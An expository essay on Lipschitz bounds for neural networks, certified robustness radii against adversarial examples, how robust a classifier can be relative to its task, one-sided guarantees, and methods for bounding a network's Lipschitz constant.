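# Lipschitz bounds on neural networks and robustness measured against the task

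## Lipschitz constants and robustness certificates

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, then moving the input by a distance d, from any starting point and in any direction, moves the output by at most L times d. The function 3x has constant 3. The function x² has none over the whole number line, since its slope grows without limit, but between 0 and 1 its constant is 2. The condition is named after Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903), a professor of mathematics at Bonn. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the inequality to his 1864 study of Fourier series.

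A neural network is also a function, for instance from an image to a list of scores. A known upper limit on its Lipschitz constant gives a proof, called a certificate, that small changes to the input cannot change the network's answer. It is harder to decide how small the limit should be, because the correct answer also changes with the input.

### Adversarial examples and distances

Interest in such proofs grew after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took correctly classified images and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a different label. They succeeded on every image and every network they studied, and the altered images, which they named adversarial examples, were hard to tell from the originals. Random noise does far less harm. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values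 from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero, whereas Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left about half of them correctly classified.

Whether a change to an image is small depends on how we measure distance. Write δ for the list of changes to the pixels. The Euclidean distance, written ℓ2 or ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The largest-coordinate distance, written ℓ∞ or ‖δ‖∞, is the biggest change to any single pixel. Changes with about the same ℓ2 distance can have very different ℓ∞ distances. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and shifting each of them by 0.036 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1 and an ℓ∞ distance of 0.036. Turning one pixel from black (0) to white (1) gives a distance of 1 under both measures.

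Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used ℓ∞ to explain how invisible changes add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size m, and every pixel shifts by ε in whichever direction raises the score. The score then rises by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of pixels, while the ℓ∞ distance stays at ε. In one demonstration, they changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave a photograph with ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

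### Scores, margins and the two constants

The networks here are chains of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers h by a matrix of weights W, adds a fixed list b, and replaces every negative result with zero. This last operation, max(0, t), is called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. The final layer usually omits it and produces one score per class. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score, and its margin is the gap between the two highest scores. The Lipschitz definition applies to the scores rather than the answer, because the answer jumps when the input crosses the boundary between two classes. As Brau and colleagues point out, this means that no classifier that gives more than one answer can be Lipschitz.

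The global Lipschitz constant of the scores f is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂ for all inputs x and x′.

A local Lipschitz constant satisfies the same inequality for all pairs of inputs inside a stated region, usually a ball around one input. It is never larger than the global constant and can be much smaller.

### The margin certificate

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, combined the margin and the constant into a certificate that takes a few lines to prove. Suppose the scores f are L-Lipschitz in ℓ2. Let A be the winning class at an input x and B any other class. Change the input by δ, and let a and b be the resulting changes in the scores of A and B. The difference between the two scores changes by a − b, and

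|a − b| ≤ |a| + |b| ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²) ≤ √2 · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂.

The √2 appears because (|a| − |b|)² is never negative, which rearranges to (|a| + |b|)² ≤ 2(a² + b²). Since a and b are two coordinates of the change in f, √(a² + b²) cannot exceed the length of the whole change, and the Lipschitz condition limits that length to L·‖δ‖₂. The difference of two scores is therefore itself a Lipschitz function, with constant √2·L. At x this difference is at least the margin M, so B cannot overtake A as long as √2·L·‖δ‖₂ is less than M. The argument holds for every B, and so the answer stays the same for all changes smaller than

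M / (√2 · L).

This distance is a certified radius. With a margin of 1 and L = 1, it is 1/√2, or about 0.707. Nobody can certify a larger radius from the margin and L alone, because some classifiers reach a tie at exactly this distance. One example takes a single number t as input and has the two scores t/√2 and −t/√2, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. At t = 1/√2 the scores are 0.5 and −0.5, a margin of 1, and they tie at t = 0, which is 1/√2 away.

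The √2 requires a Lipschitz constant for the whole list of scores. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) also give a radius of M/(K_A + K_B), which uses a separate constant for each score. This radius is only 0.5 when the margin M and both constants are 1. The factor also becomes 2 when changes in both inputs and scores are measured in ℓ∞.

Dividing the margin by L matters because the margin's scale is arbitrary. Multiplying the last layer of a network by ten makes every margin and the Lipschitz constant ten times larger, but moves no input further from a boundary. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. ResNet-56, an ordinary image network, has a margin of 10.2 and loses all of it within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network, built so that its constant is at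 most 1, certifies a radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph. By the formula, its margin must be about 0.34, roughly a thirtieth of ResNet-56's. ResNet-56 must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 100 for its margin to fall by 10.2 over a distance of 0.07. A large margin alone is therefore not evidence of robustness. A single image proves little about networks in general, but if anything, the comparison understates the difference on this one, because ResNet-56's answer is known to change at 0.07, while 0.24 is only the distance up to which the other network's answer is guaranteed to hold.

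### Local or global?

A local constant can go into the same formula, but the version in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) covers changes up to size ε only if the constant is valid over the whole ball of radius ε. Suppose the margin is 1 and the local constant is 0.5 within a distance of 1. The formula gives a radius of 1.41, but the proof covers changes only up to size 1, because the function could be much steeper outside the ball. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) handles this by considering balls of every radius and keeping the best certificate.

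They also thought a global constant was the wrong tool. They argued that an ideal robust classifier has scores that are almost flat over large regions and change sharply between classes, so its global constant reflects only the sharp transitions and gives poor certificates in the flat parts. In their experiments with small networks, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. Leino and colleagues have a good answer to the general argument. They proved that for any finite set of inputs that a two-class network certifies with local constants, another function gives the same answers on those inputs and certifies all of them with a global constant. Its score grows in proportion to the distance from the class boundary, so it is equally steep everywhere and needs no sharp transition. They admit that training may not find such a function. A local constant therefore helps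 with an already trained network, but a global one can do as well when one is free to choose the network. The global constant also takes less computation, because it is computed once, while a local constant must be computed for every input.

### From layers to a whole network

Training does not give the value of a network's Lipschitz constant. The usual way to find an upper bound is the composition rule. If one function stretches distances by at most L₁ and a second by at most L₂, then applying the second to the output of the first stretches distances by at most L₁·L₂.

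For a layer the relevant factor is easy to describe. Multiplying by W stretches a vector by at most the spectral norm of W, written ‖W‖, which is the matrix's largest singular value. Adding b shifts both inputs equally and leaves their distance alone. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. A network with K layers therefore satisfies

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖,

and this is the product bound. Szegedy and colleagues had already set it out in 2013 and computed the factors for AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time. Its eight weight layers had bounds between 2.75 and 11. Multiplied together they come to about 793,000, leaving aside any normalisation layers, and with that value a margin of 10 would certify a radius of roughly 0.000009.

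That number does not necessarily mean that AlexNet is so fragile, since the product bound is often far above the true constant. Szegedy and colleagues stressed that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, although a small one rules them out. Designers usually build 1-Lipschitz networks by keeping every factor at most 1, so that the product is also at most 1. These networks also need good margins for their certificates to be useful.

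### What a certificate proves

A certificate can hold for a wrong answer, because it proves only that the answer is stable. If a network labels a cat as a dog with a large margin, the certificate guarantees that it will also label every nearby image as a dog. The extreme case is a classifier that ignores its input. Its Lipschitz constant is 0 and its answer never changes, but with ten equally common classes it is right only one time in ten.

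The standard measure is therefore certified accuracy at a radius ε, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. For an L-Lipschitz network, this is the share of test inputs on which the correct class's score exceeds every other class's score by at least √2·L·ε. At ε = 0, certified accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. At larger radii, it is a lower bound on the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and robust, since an input can be robust without a proof that it is.

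Terminology varies slightly. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, call a classifier certifiably robust at an input only if it gives the correct label throughout the ball. This is easy to check on a test set, where the correct labels are known. In use they are not, so the calculation can show only that the prediction is stable, meaning that it stays the same throughout the ball. A useful classifier also cannot be stable at every input, because some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between two labels.

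Lipschitz certificates compete with several other responses to adversarial examples. Adversarial training attacks the network while it is learning and trains it to give the right label anyway, but the attacks find only some of the harmful changes, so the resulting network may be hard to fool but has no proof of robustness. Formal verification uses a solver to check whether any allowed change alters the answer. This problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast in all cases, and Leino and colleagues reported in 2021 that most such tools timed out after minutes or hours, or ran out of memory, on moderately large image networks. Faster verifiers simplify the problem but sometimes return no verdict. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and returns the classifier's most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019),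 in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the top two answers under noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the radius is 1.16. But one can only estimate those probabilities by sampling. Cohen's team drew 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023), and Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, still put the usual number at 10,000 to 100,000. Given a valid bound on L, a Lipschitz certificate is deterministic and needs only one pass through the network.

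### Choosing a standard

None of this determines how large a certified radius or how small a Lipschitz constant should be. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested a standard based on the precision of the equipment. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier should not react to smaller pixel changes when the classes are well separated. Szegedy and colleagues used human perception instead, arguing that imperceptible changes do not normally change an object's class.

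Both are reasonable minimums, but neither sets an upper limit on how much change a classifier should tolerate. A large enough change can turn a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8, and a classifier that still answered 3 would be wrong. Hein and Andriushchenko found that, after training for robustness, some of the changes needed to alter a classifier's answer were so large that they also changed the image's true class. The right tolerance also varies from task to task. Goodfellow and colleagues accepted pixel changes of 0.25 in either direction on MNIST, about 64 times the 8-bit limit, because each pixel there roughly records ink or no ink and people can still read the digits.

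That last figure comes from the task, which seems the right place to look for a standard. Every task has a target function, which gives the correct answer for every input and has its own rate of change. How small should a network's Lipschitz constant be relative to the target function's variation?

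## What it means to be more robust than the task

The comparison is simplest when the correct answer is a number, such as a price or a temperature. The task constant L* is the Lipschitz constant of the target function f*, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the model f. The robustness ratio is k = L*/L. If k = 2, the model's output never changes faster than half the target function's steepest rate. When the answers are labels, the ratio at an input is the certified radius divided by the task radius, which is the distance from that input to the nearest input with a different correct label. Under both definitions, a ratio above 1 means the model is more robust than the task.

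Certificates usually underestimate a network's robustness, so a ratio calculated from them is a lower bound on the true ratio. A calculated ratio above 1 therefore shows that the network is more robust than its task, which has consequences for its accuracy, but a ratio of 0.1 does not show that it is less robust.

### Numerical outputs

Take two inputs u and v between which the correct answer changes at the task's full rate, so that |f*(u) − f*(v)| = L*·‖u − v‖. The model's answers at these inputs differ by at most L·‖u − v‖, which is 1/k of that amount. By the triangle inequality,

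|f*(u) − f*(v)| ≤ |f*(u) − f(u)| + |f(u) − f(v)| + |f(v) − f*(v)|.

The middle term is at most |f*(u) − f*(v)|/k. The other two terms are the model's errors at u and v, so these errors add up to at least (1 − 1/k)·|f*(u) − f*(v)|, and the larger of them is at least

(1 − 1/k) · |f*(u) − f*(v)| / 2.

This is positive for k above 1. No architecture or training method can avoid it, because the argument depends only on the model's Lipschitz constant.

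For f*(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1 and k = 2, the model's slope can be at most 1/2, so by the formula its worst error is at least 1/4. The function 1/4 + x/2 achieves this. It is right at x = 1/2, too high by 1/4 at x = 0 and too low by 1/4 at x = 1. For other values of k above 1, the best model is 1/2 + (x − 1/2)/k, with a worst error of about 0.045 at k = 1.1 and 0.45 at k = 10. As k grows, the model approaches the constant 1/2, which is perfectly stable but gives the same output for every input. Conversely, if a user will accept errors of up to 0.05, k can be as high as 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.11.

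The same ratio can cost much less on another task. The function x² has a constant of 2 on this interval, but its slope gets close to 2 only near x = 1. A model with a constant of 1 again has k = 2, and it can keep its error down to 1/8 everywhere by following x² + 1/8 up to x = 1/2 and x − 1/8 from there on. For any target function with a single numerical output, the smallest possible worst error of a model with constant L is half the largest value that

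|f*(u) − f*(v)| − L · ‖u − v‖

takes over all pairs of inputs. The triangle inequality shows that no model does better. To build a model that does this well, take for each x the smallest value of f*(u) + L·‖x − u‖ over all u, and add the permitted error. A rise that is steep but small is therefore cheap to smooth out, while a large rise at a steady rate is expensive.

A single global ratio also does not show where the model is steep. Suppose the correct answer is 0 for inputs up to 0.9 and then climbs to 1 with a slope of 10. The task constant is 10, so a model with a constant of 10 has a ratio of 1. This model could have a sawtooth pattern along the flat part, with teeth 0.01 high and slopes of 10. Its error would never exceed 0.01, yet an input change of 0.001 could move its output by 0.01 where the correct answer does not change.

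Comparing local constants would expose the sawtooth, but where the task is locally flat, its local constant is 0, so any model that varies there at all has a ratio of 0. A pointwise standard for numerical outputs therefore needs some tolerance, such as allowing the model's output to change by 0.01 more than the correct answer does.

Accuracy provides such a tolerance if it holds on every input. If a model is always within e of the target, its output cannot change by more than L*d + 2e when the input moves by d. Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020) similarly argue in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier* that a classifier that labeled every possible input correctly would be robust by definition. Adversarial examples exist because networks are accurate on typical inputs but much less accurate on unusual inputs nearby.

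### Why labels need a different ratio

L*/L is a poor measure of robustness when the targets are class labels turned into numbers. Suppose cat is 0 and dog is 1. Where the two classes touch, the target function jumps and so has no finite Lipschitz constant, and every network with a finite constant would count as infinitely more robust than the task. If the classes are at least D apart, the labels have a constant of at most 1/D on the inputs that belong to a class, but this constant depends on the numbers chosen for the labels and would be ten times larger with 0 and 10.

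The model's constant is just as arbitrary, because rescaling the scores changes it along with the margins. So a classifier with a constant of 1 may be no more robust than one with a constant of 100, depending on their margins. Numerical tasks do not have this problem, because the target function fixes the units. A model of house prices that divided all its answers by 1,000 would be wrong. The ratio for labels uses radii because they are distances between inputs, which rescaling the scores does not affect.

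### The ceilings for labels

Suppose a classifier answers correctly at x and its certified radius there exceeds the task radius. Then some input x′ within the certified radius has a different correct label. The certificate proves that the classifier gives x′ the same answer as x, which is wrong for x′. A ratio above 1 at a correctly classified input therefore proves that the classifier makes a mistake nearby.

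A second ceiling comes from looking at two inputs together. Let u and v belong to different classes, at a distance D, and suppose the classifier is right on both, with certified radii a and b. If a + b were more than D, some point on the line between them would be closer than a to u and closer than b to v, and the classifier would have to give it both answers. Therefore

a + b ≤ D,

and if both inputs are to have the same guarantee, neither can have more than D/2. For a whole task, Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, point out that a classifier can be right with a radius of r on all the data only if the classes are at least 2r apart.

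A radius of D/2 can give a ratio of 1/2 or 1, depending on which inputs have a correct label. Suppose u and v are photographs and the points between them are mixtures of the two. If the mixtures have no correct label, the task radius is D at both u and v. The two ratios then add up to at most 1, so if they are equal, each is at most 1/2. If every mixture has a correct label, and the label switches halfway, the task radius is D/2 and the same classifier has a ratio of 1. The distance between two examples in a dataset does not depend on whether the points between them have correct labels, so dividing by such distances should give equal ratios of at most 1/2.

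There is a simple classifier that reaches this ceiling. Let d_A(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input of class A, let d_B(x) be the same for class B, and use the score

s(x) = (d_B(x) − d_A(x)) / 2,

with the answer A when s is positive and B when it is negative. Moving x by δ changes its distance to any fixed point by at most ‖δ‖, so d_A and d_B each change by at most ‖δ‖. Their difference changes by at most 2‖δ‖, and half of it by at most ‖δ‖. The score is therefore 1-Lipschitz. Its sign cannot change until the input has moved by at least |s(x)|, which makes |s(x)| a certified radius. (The factor √2 from the margin certificate does not arise, because there is one score and a fixed threshold.)

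At an input of class A, d_A is 0, so the certified radius is d_B/2. If there is a gap between the classes, this classifier therefore labels every input of both classes correctly and certifies each one up to half its distance to the other class. This radius is D/2 for the closest pair and larger for inputs further from the other class.

Some inputs could have an even larger radius than the score certifies. Suppose class A has inputs at 0 and 0.9 on a line and class B has one at 1. The classifier switches its answer at 0.95, but the score at 0 is only 0.5. If the score is instead the distance to the switching point, as in the function Leino and colleagues used in their argument for global constants, it certifies 0.95 at 0. The input at 1 then has a radius of 0.05, so the two radii add up to 1, the distance between the inputs.

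Calculating either score requires knowing every possible input of both classes. The scores show what the geometry of a task permits, but not whether a network with a bounded Lipschitz constant can represent them.

### The trouble with a single radius

Most work on certified robustness sets one radius for all inputs. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2018) defines astuteness as the share of inputs from the data distribution that a classifier labels correctly with a robustness radius of at least r. Certified accuracy is the part of that share for which someone has proved this robustness.

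Chowdhury and Urner showed that choosing too large an r can make robustness conflict with accuracy. In one example, a task has just two equally common inputs, which have different labels and are closer together than r. A classifier that labels both correctly fails the robustness requirement on both, because each has the other within distance r. A constant classifier mislabels one input but meets the requirement on the other, so it has half the robust error, and no classifier can do better. Even ideal training for robustness at this radius could therefore produce a classifier that ignores its input. Chowdhury and Urner also proved that a slightly excessive r can cause this conflict even when there is a clear gap between the classes. In the tasks they constructed, the most robust classifier at such a radius and the most accurate one disagree on half of the data.

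A radius that is too small causes the opposite problem. Their example has four points in a plane. On the left, (−1, 0.9) and (−1, 1.1) belong to different classes, and so do (1, 0.9) and (1, 2) on the right. The left pair is only 0.2 apart, so no boundary can give both of its points a radius above 0.1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 satisfies a uniform requirement of 0.1, but it gives (1, 0.9) a radius of only 0.1. The right pair is 1.1 apart, so a boundary that rose to 1.45 on that side would give both of its points a radius of 0.55. Under the uniform requirement, the two boundaries are equally good.

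Their margin rate Φ(r) can be used to choose a single radius for all inputs. It is the share of the data that lies within r of the boundary of an ideal classifier. This ideal classifier is the most accurate one possible, extended to the empty parts of the space by giving each point the label of the nearest class. If r is small enough that Φ(r) is at most ε, the most robust classifier at radius r is at most ε less accurate than the most accurate one. When each input has only one correct label, the two classifiers also disagree on at most ε of the data.

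An earlier idea, probabilistic Lipschitzness, describes tasks in a similar way. Urner, Wulff and Ben-David (2013) used it in *PLAL* for active learning, where an algorithm obtains labels for only some examples and fills in the rest. An ordinary Lipschitz condition with constant L on labels of 0 and 1 would keep all differently labelled inputs at least 1/L apart. Probabilistic Lipschitzness allows exceptions but limits how common they are. For every distance λ, the share of inputs with differently labelled data within λ must be at most a stated function φ(λ). For data spread evenly from 0 to 1 with the label changing at 1/2, φ(λ) = 2λ, so a tenth of the inputs are within 0.05 of the other class. If the data thin out towards the boundary, φ falls much faster as λ shrinks.

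The condition was meant to reduce the number of labels, but it can also be used to determine how much robustness a task allows. At most a share φ(2r) of the inputs are within 2r of the other class. The distance-difference classifier certifies a radius of half each input's distance to the other class, so it is correct with a certified radius of at least r on at least a share 1 − φ(2r) of the inputs. But the condition is an assumption about the task, and someone who has only examples would still have to estimate φ.

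### Regions that follow the task

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, dropped the single radius altogether and gave each input its own region. They consider two classes and allow noisy labels, so that an input may have one label with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The most accurate classifier possible, called the Bayes optimal classifier, always gives the likelier label. Around an input x they put the region

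V_x = all points that are closer to x than to any input whose likelier label is different.

Inputs for which both labels are equally likely count as the other class. A classifier passes at x if it gives the right label throughout V_x. V_x is usually not a ball. It can extend far in directions away from the other class, but it ends halfway to the nearest input of that class. The largest ball around x that fits inside V_x therefore has a radius of half the distance to the other class, which is the upper limit for an equal guarantee.

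The classifier that passes this test gives every point the more likely label of the nearest real input. It is a more general form of the classifier from the previous pages. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that it is right throughout V_x as often as the Bayes optimal classifier is right at x, so the robustness does not reduce accuracy. They also proved that no equally accurate classifier can have a strictly larger region around every input. Other classifiers can have larger regions around some inputs, but only if they lose part of the region around others.

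A classifier trained on finitely many examples cannot be expected to learn the exact boundary. The paper therefore also defines a smaller region, V_x^κ, where κ is a number between 0 and 1. It contains the points whose distance to x is less than κ times their distance to the other class. If the nearest input of the other class is at distance D from x, the region extends κD/(1 + κ) toward it, which is a third of the distance for κ = 0.5 and an eleventh for κ = 0.1.

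They call a learning method neighbourhood consistent if it succeeds on these regions for every κ below 1 as the data grow. More exactly, for any data distribution and any small ε and δ, a large enough training set must give, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier that is right throughout V_x^κ on a share of the data within ε of the best possible accuracy. Their theorems cover several classical methods:

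- The k-nearest-neighbour method takes a majority vote among the k training examples closest to an input. With n training examples, it reaches the best possible accuracy if k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to 0. For neighbourhood consistency, k must also grow faster than log n.
- Kernel classifiers let all training examples vote, with weights that fall with distance. They are neighbourhood consistent if, among other conditions, the weights fall faster than any power of the distance and the width of the weighting shrinks slowly enough.
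- Histogram classifiers divide the space into cells and take a vote in each. They can fail however much data there is, because the regions V_x^κ may extend into cells that never contain an example.

The condition on log n is needed because the vote must be correct at every point of a region, whereas ordinary accuracy allows errors at a few points. In the counterexample, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an input x has the positive label with probability x. Slightly above 1/2, the labels are almost evenly mixed, so if k is at most a constant multiple of log n, some groups of k neighbours will have the wrong majority.

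Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri checked the theory on finite samples using an artificial task of overlaid circles at different scales. A fifth of the labels were wrong at random, so the best possible result was 80%. With exponentially falling weights, the share of test points with the right label throughout their regions approached 80% for κ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, more slowly for larger κ. With weights that fell only as a power of the distance, accuracy was good, but the results on the regions got worse as κ increased. The experiment was small, with three trials of 20 test points for each setting, and it relied on full knowledge of the distribution. As Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri say, nobody can compute these regions for a real task, because the regions depend on exactly where inputs of each class can occur.

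Chowdhury and Urner independently arrived at the same ideal classifier and used it to define a measure of error, the adaptive robust loss. A classifier fails at an input if its label is wrong, or if the largest ball around the input on which its label stays constant is smaller than the ideal classifier's. The ideal classifier's robust error under this measure equals its ordinary error, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict.

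The two proposals can differ at a given input. In the earlier example with class A at 0 and 0.9 and class B at 1, the ideal classifier switches at 0.95, so the adaptive loss requires a radius of 0.95 at the input 0. The region V_x for the same input ends at 0.5 on the side facing class B but extends without limit on the other.

Since the ideal classifier is unknown, Chowdhury and Urner also give a version for a dataset. For each example, they measure the distance ρ to the nearest example with a different label, and require the classifier to give the example's own label everywhere within c·ρ of it. Balls with different labels never overlap as long as c is at most 1/2. This is the same halving as before, since two examples with different labels at a distance D each have a ρ of at most D. They suggested checking a ball by testing random points in it, which can miss a failure. A Lipschitz certificate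 with a radius of at least c·ρ would prove that the prediction is the same throughout the ball, so certified accuracy with a radius of c·ρ instead of a fixed ε is a practical measure of robustness relative to the task.

Its weakness is that ρ comes from a sample. The nearest example of another class in a dataset is usually further away than the nearest possible one, so ρ tends to be too large and the ratio of certified radius to ρ too small. A ball of radius ρ/2 may even contain unseen inputs of the other class, and a classifier that meets the requirement must then misclassify them. A wrong label instead makes ρ too small for every correctly labelled example near it.

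Chowdhury and Urner proved that if each input has a single correct label, a nearest-neighbour classifier still approaches perfect accuracy as the sample grows when random points from balls with c = 1/2 are added to its training data. But the number of examples their theorem requires contains the factor 3^d, where d is the number of input coordinates. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, that factor alone has 375 digits. Fewer examples may be enough, but the theorem gives no guarantee at realistic sample sizes. The title of the fuller version, *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2022), states their conclusion. It holds for their definition of robustness, which never requires more than the task allows.

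### An intrinsic score

Giraudon and colleagues tried to adjust for the difficulty of each input without measuring distances between classes. They objected to averaging a classifier's radii over a test set because the average depends on which inputs the set contains. Any accurate classifier must have small radii at inputs close to a boundary, so a test set with many such inputs makes every classifier look fragile.

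Giraudon and colleagues divide each radius by a quantity calculated from the classifier's loss, the penalty minimized in training. This works exactly for two-class logistic regression, which has a single linear score β·x + β₀. If the score favours the correct class by m, the loss is ℓ = log(1 + e^(−m)) and the radius, or distance to the boundary, is m/‖β‖. The quantity is −log(e^ℓ − 1), which equals m, so dividing the radius by it leaves 1/‖β‖ for every correctly classified input. For deep networks, they claim only that the radius grows roughly in proportion to this quantity, and they support the claim with experiments.

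The method needs the classifier's loss and its true radii, which are hard to compute. It needs no knowledge of the target function beyond the test labels, so the score doesn't measure robustness relative to the task. The score also has the rescaling problem, since multiplying β and β₀ by ten divides it by ten without changing the boundary or any of the radii. Two classifiers that give the same answer to every input can therefore get very different scores, and I see no way to interpret the difference unless something else fixes the scale.

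### One-sided robustness

A ratio above 1 forces mistakes, but some mistakes matter much less than others. Someone who sends a phishing email wants the spam filter to pass it as harmless, and never wants a harmless email flagged as spam. *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature-convex neural networks* (Pfrommer, 2023), an article for general readers, lists malware detection and financial fraud among similar cases. In all of them, only one class, the dangerous one, needs a guarantee, which is the strongest argument for a ratio above 1.

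If a dangerous input and a harmless one are a distance D apart, their certified radii still cannot add up to more than D. But the dangerous input's radius, which is the one that matters, can now be D instead of D/2, and the network still classifies both inputs correctly.

Any robustness beyond that causes false alarms. To give every dangerous input a robustness radius of R, a classifier must flag every point closer than R to any dangerous input. Flagging only these points is enough. If A is the dangerous class, the 1-Lipschitz score R − d_A(x) is positive at exactly these points. The false alarms are the harmless inputs closer than R to a dangerous one, and no classifier with the same guarantee has fewer.

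Suppose dangerous inputs start at 1 on a line and harmless ones are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. An equal guarantee gives the closest harmless and dangerous inputs 0.05 each. A one-sided guarantee of 0.1 for dangerous inputs causes no false alarms. If that guarantee is raised to R = 0.2, the ratio at the dangerous input 1 is 2, and the classifier flags all harmless inputs above 0.8, or about 11% of them. Whether this is acceptable depends on how rare the danger is. With 1,000 harmless inputs for every dangerous one, the classifier raises about 110 false alarms for each real detection.

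The same choice exists for numerical outputs. A model of the load on a bridge may be allowed to overestimate but never underestimate. For f*(x) = x between 0 and 1 and k = 2, the best such model is 1/2 + x/2. Its worst error is 1/2, twice that of the best model without this restriction.

Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, designed a type of network for one-sided guarantees. It applies a simple map φ to the input, followed by a convex function g, and answers "dangerous" when g(φ(x)) is positive. A convex function never drops below its tangent plane. However far the input moves, the score therefore cannot fall faster than its slope at the starting point implies, and the answer holds for all changes smaller than

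g(φ(x)) / (Lip(φ) · ‖∇g(φ(x))‖).

Here Lip(φ) is the Lipschitz constant of the map and ∇g is the gradient of g, whose length is its slope. Distances other than ℓ2 require a different measure of the gradient's length. For an ordinary network, the slope at one input would not be enough, because the network could be steeper a short distance away. Convexity limits how fast the score can fall but not how fast it can rise, so harmless inputs get no certificate from this formula.

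Adding a constant τ to the score increases every radius in the dangerous class and makes false alarms more common. In the limit, the classifier labels every input dangerous, so the radii are infinite and every harmless input is misclassified. Pfrommer and colleagues charted this trade-off for handwritten 3s and 8s. But when they compared their networks with other methods, they chose τ so that accuracy was equal on both classes, so those comparisons do not show how much larger the radii could be for a user who tolerates more false alarms.

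The convex design can also reduce accuracy. Pfrommer reports that, without the map φ, the network reached only 73.4% accuracy on its training images of cats and dogs, although the team had proved that there is a convex classifier that labels all of them correctly.

Some AI alignment researchers have hoped to exploit the same asymmetry on a larger scale. An AI system that must avoid only irrecoverable failures does not need to know precisely where they begin. It can stay very far from anything irreversibly destructive, even if this sometimes makes it too cautious. This works only if keeping that distance does not make the intended task much harder and training can produce such a system. Critics have replied that a system with a large task, such as helping to prevent a nuclear war, cannot treat avoiding catastrophe as a separate part of its work. In terms of the ratio, the disagreement is partly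 about how far useful actions lie from dangerous ones. If they are close together, a wide margin also rules out much of the useful work.

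## Computing and tightening the bound for a given network

Calculating a robustness ratio requires a value for the network's own Lipschitz constant. The product bound always provides one, but it can be far too high. Other methods get closer to the true constant but take more computing time.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that deciding whether a network's Lipschitz constant is at most a given number is NP-hard, even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do this in polynomial time for every network. A ReLU neuron has slope 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. With n neurons there are up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, and the network could be steepest in any of them. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) showed that even approximating the constant to within a fixed factor is NP-hard when changes are measured in ℓ∞.

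Two tiny networks, each with one input and two hidden neurons, show how the methods differ:

- The ramp, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), is 0 for negative x, climbs with slope 1 between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 afterwards.
- The identity network, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), equals x everywhere. For positive x only its first term is active, and for negative x only its second.

The ramp and the identity network both have a true Lipschitz constant of 1. The ramp has hidden weights (1, 1) and output weights (1, −1). Each of these vectors has length √2, so the product bound is 2. The identity network has weights (1, −1) in both layers and also gets a bound of 2. This error multiplies with depth. A chain of D identity networks still outputs x, but its product bound is 2^D, which is 1,048,576 for twenty copies.

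### Spectral norms from below and from above

The product bound takes the least computation because it needs only one spectral norm per layer. The usual way to calculate a spectral norm is power iteration, which starts with a random vector v, then repeatedly multiplies it by WᵀW and rescales it to length 1. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that W stretches most, and ‖Wv‖ approaches ‖W‖.

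This also works for convolutions, the layers that slide one small set of weights across an image. Their full matrices are often too large to store, but Scaman and Virmaux noticed that WᵀWx is the gradient of ½‖f(x) − f(0)‖², where f is the layer. Standard deep-learning software can compute this gradient without forming the matrix. Their algorithm AutoLip extends the product bound to networks that are not simple chains of layers. For a layer with a skip connection, x + g(x), it adds 1 to the bound for g.

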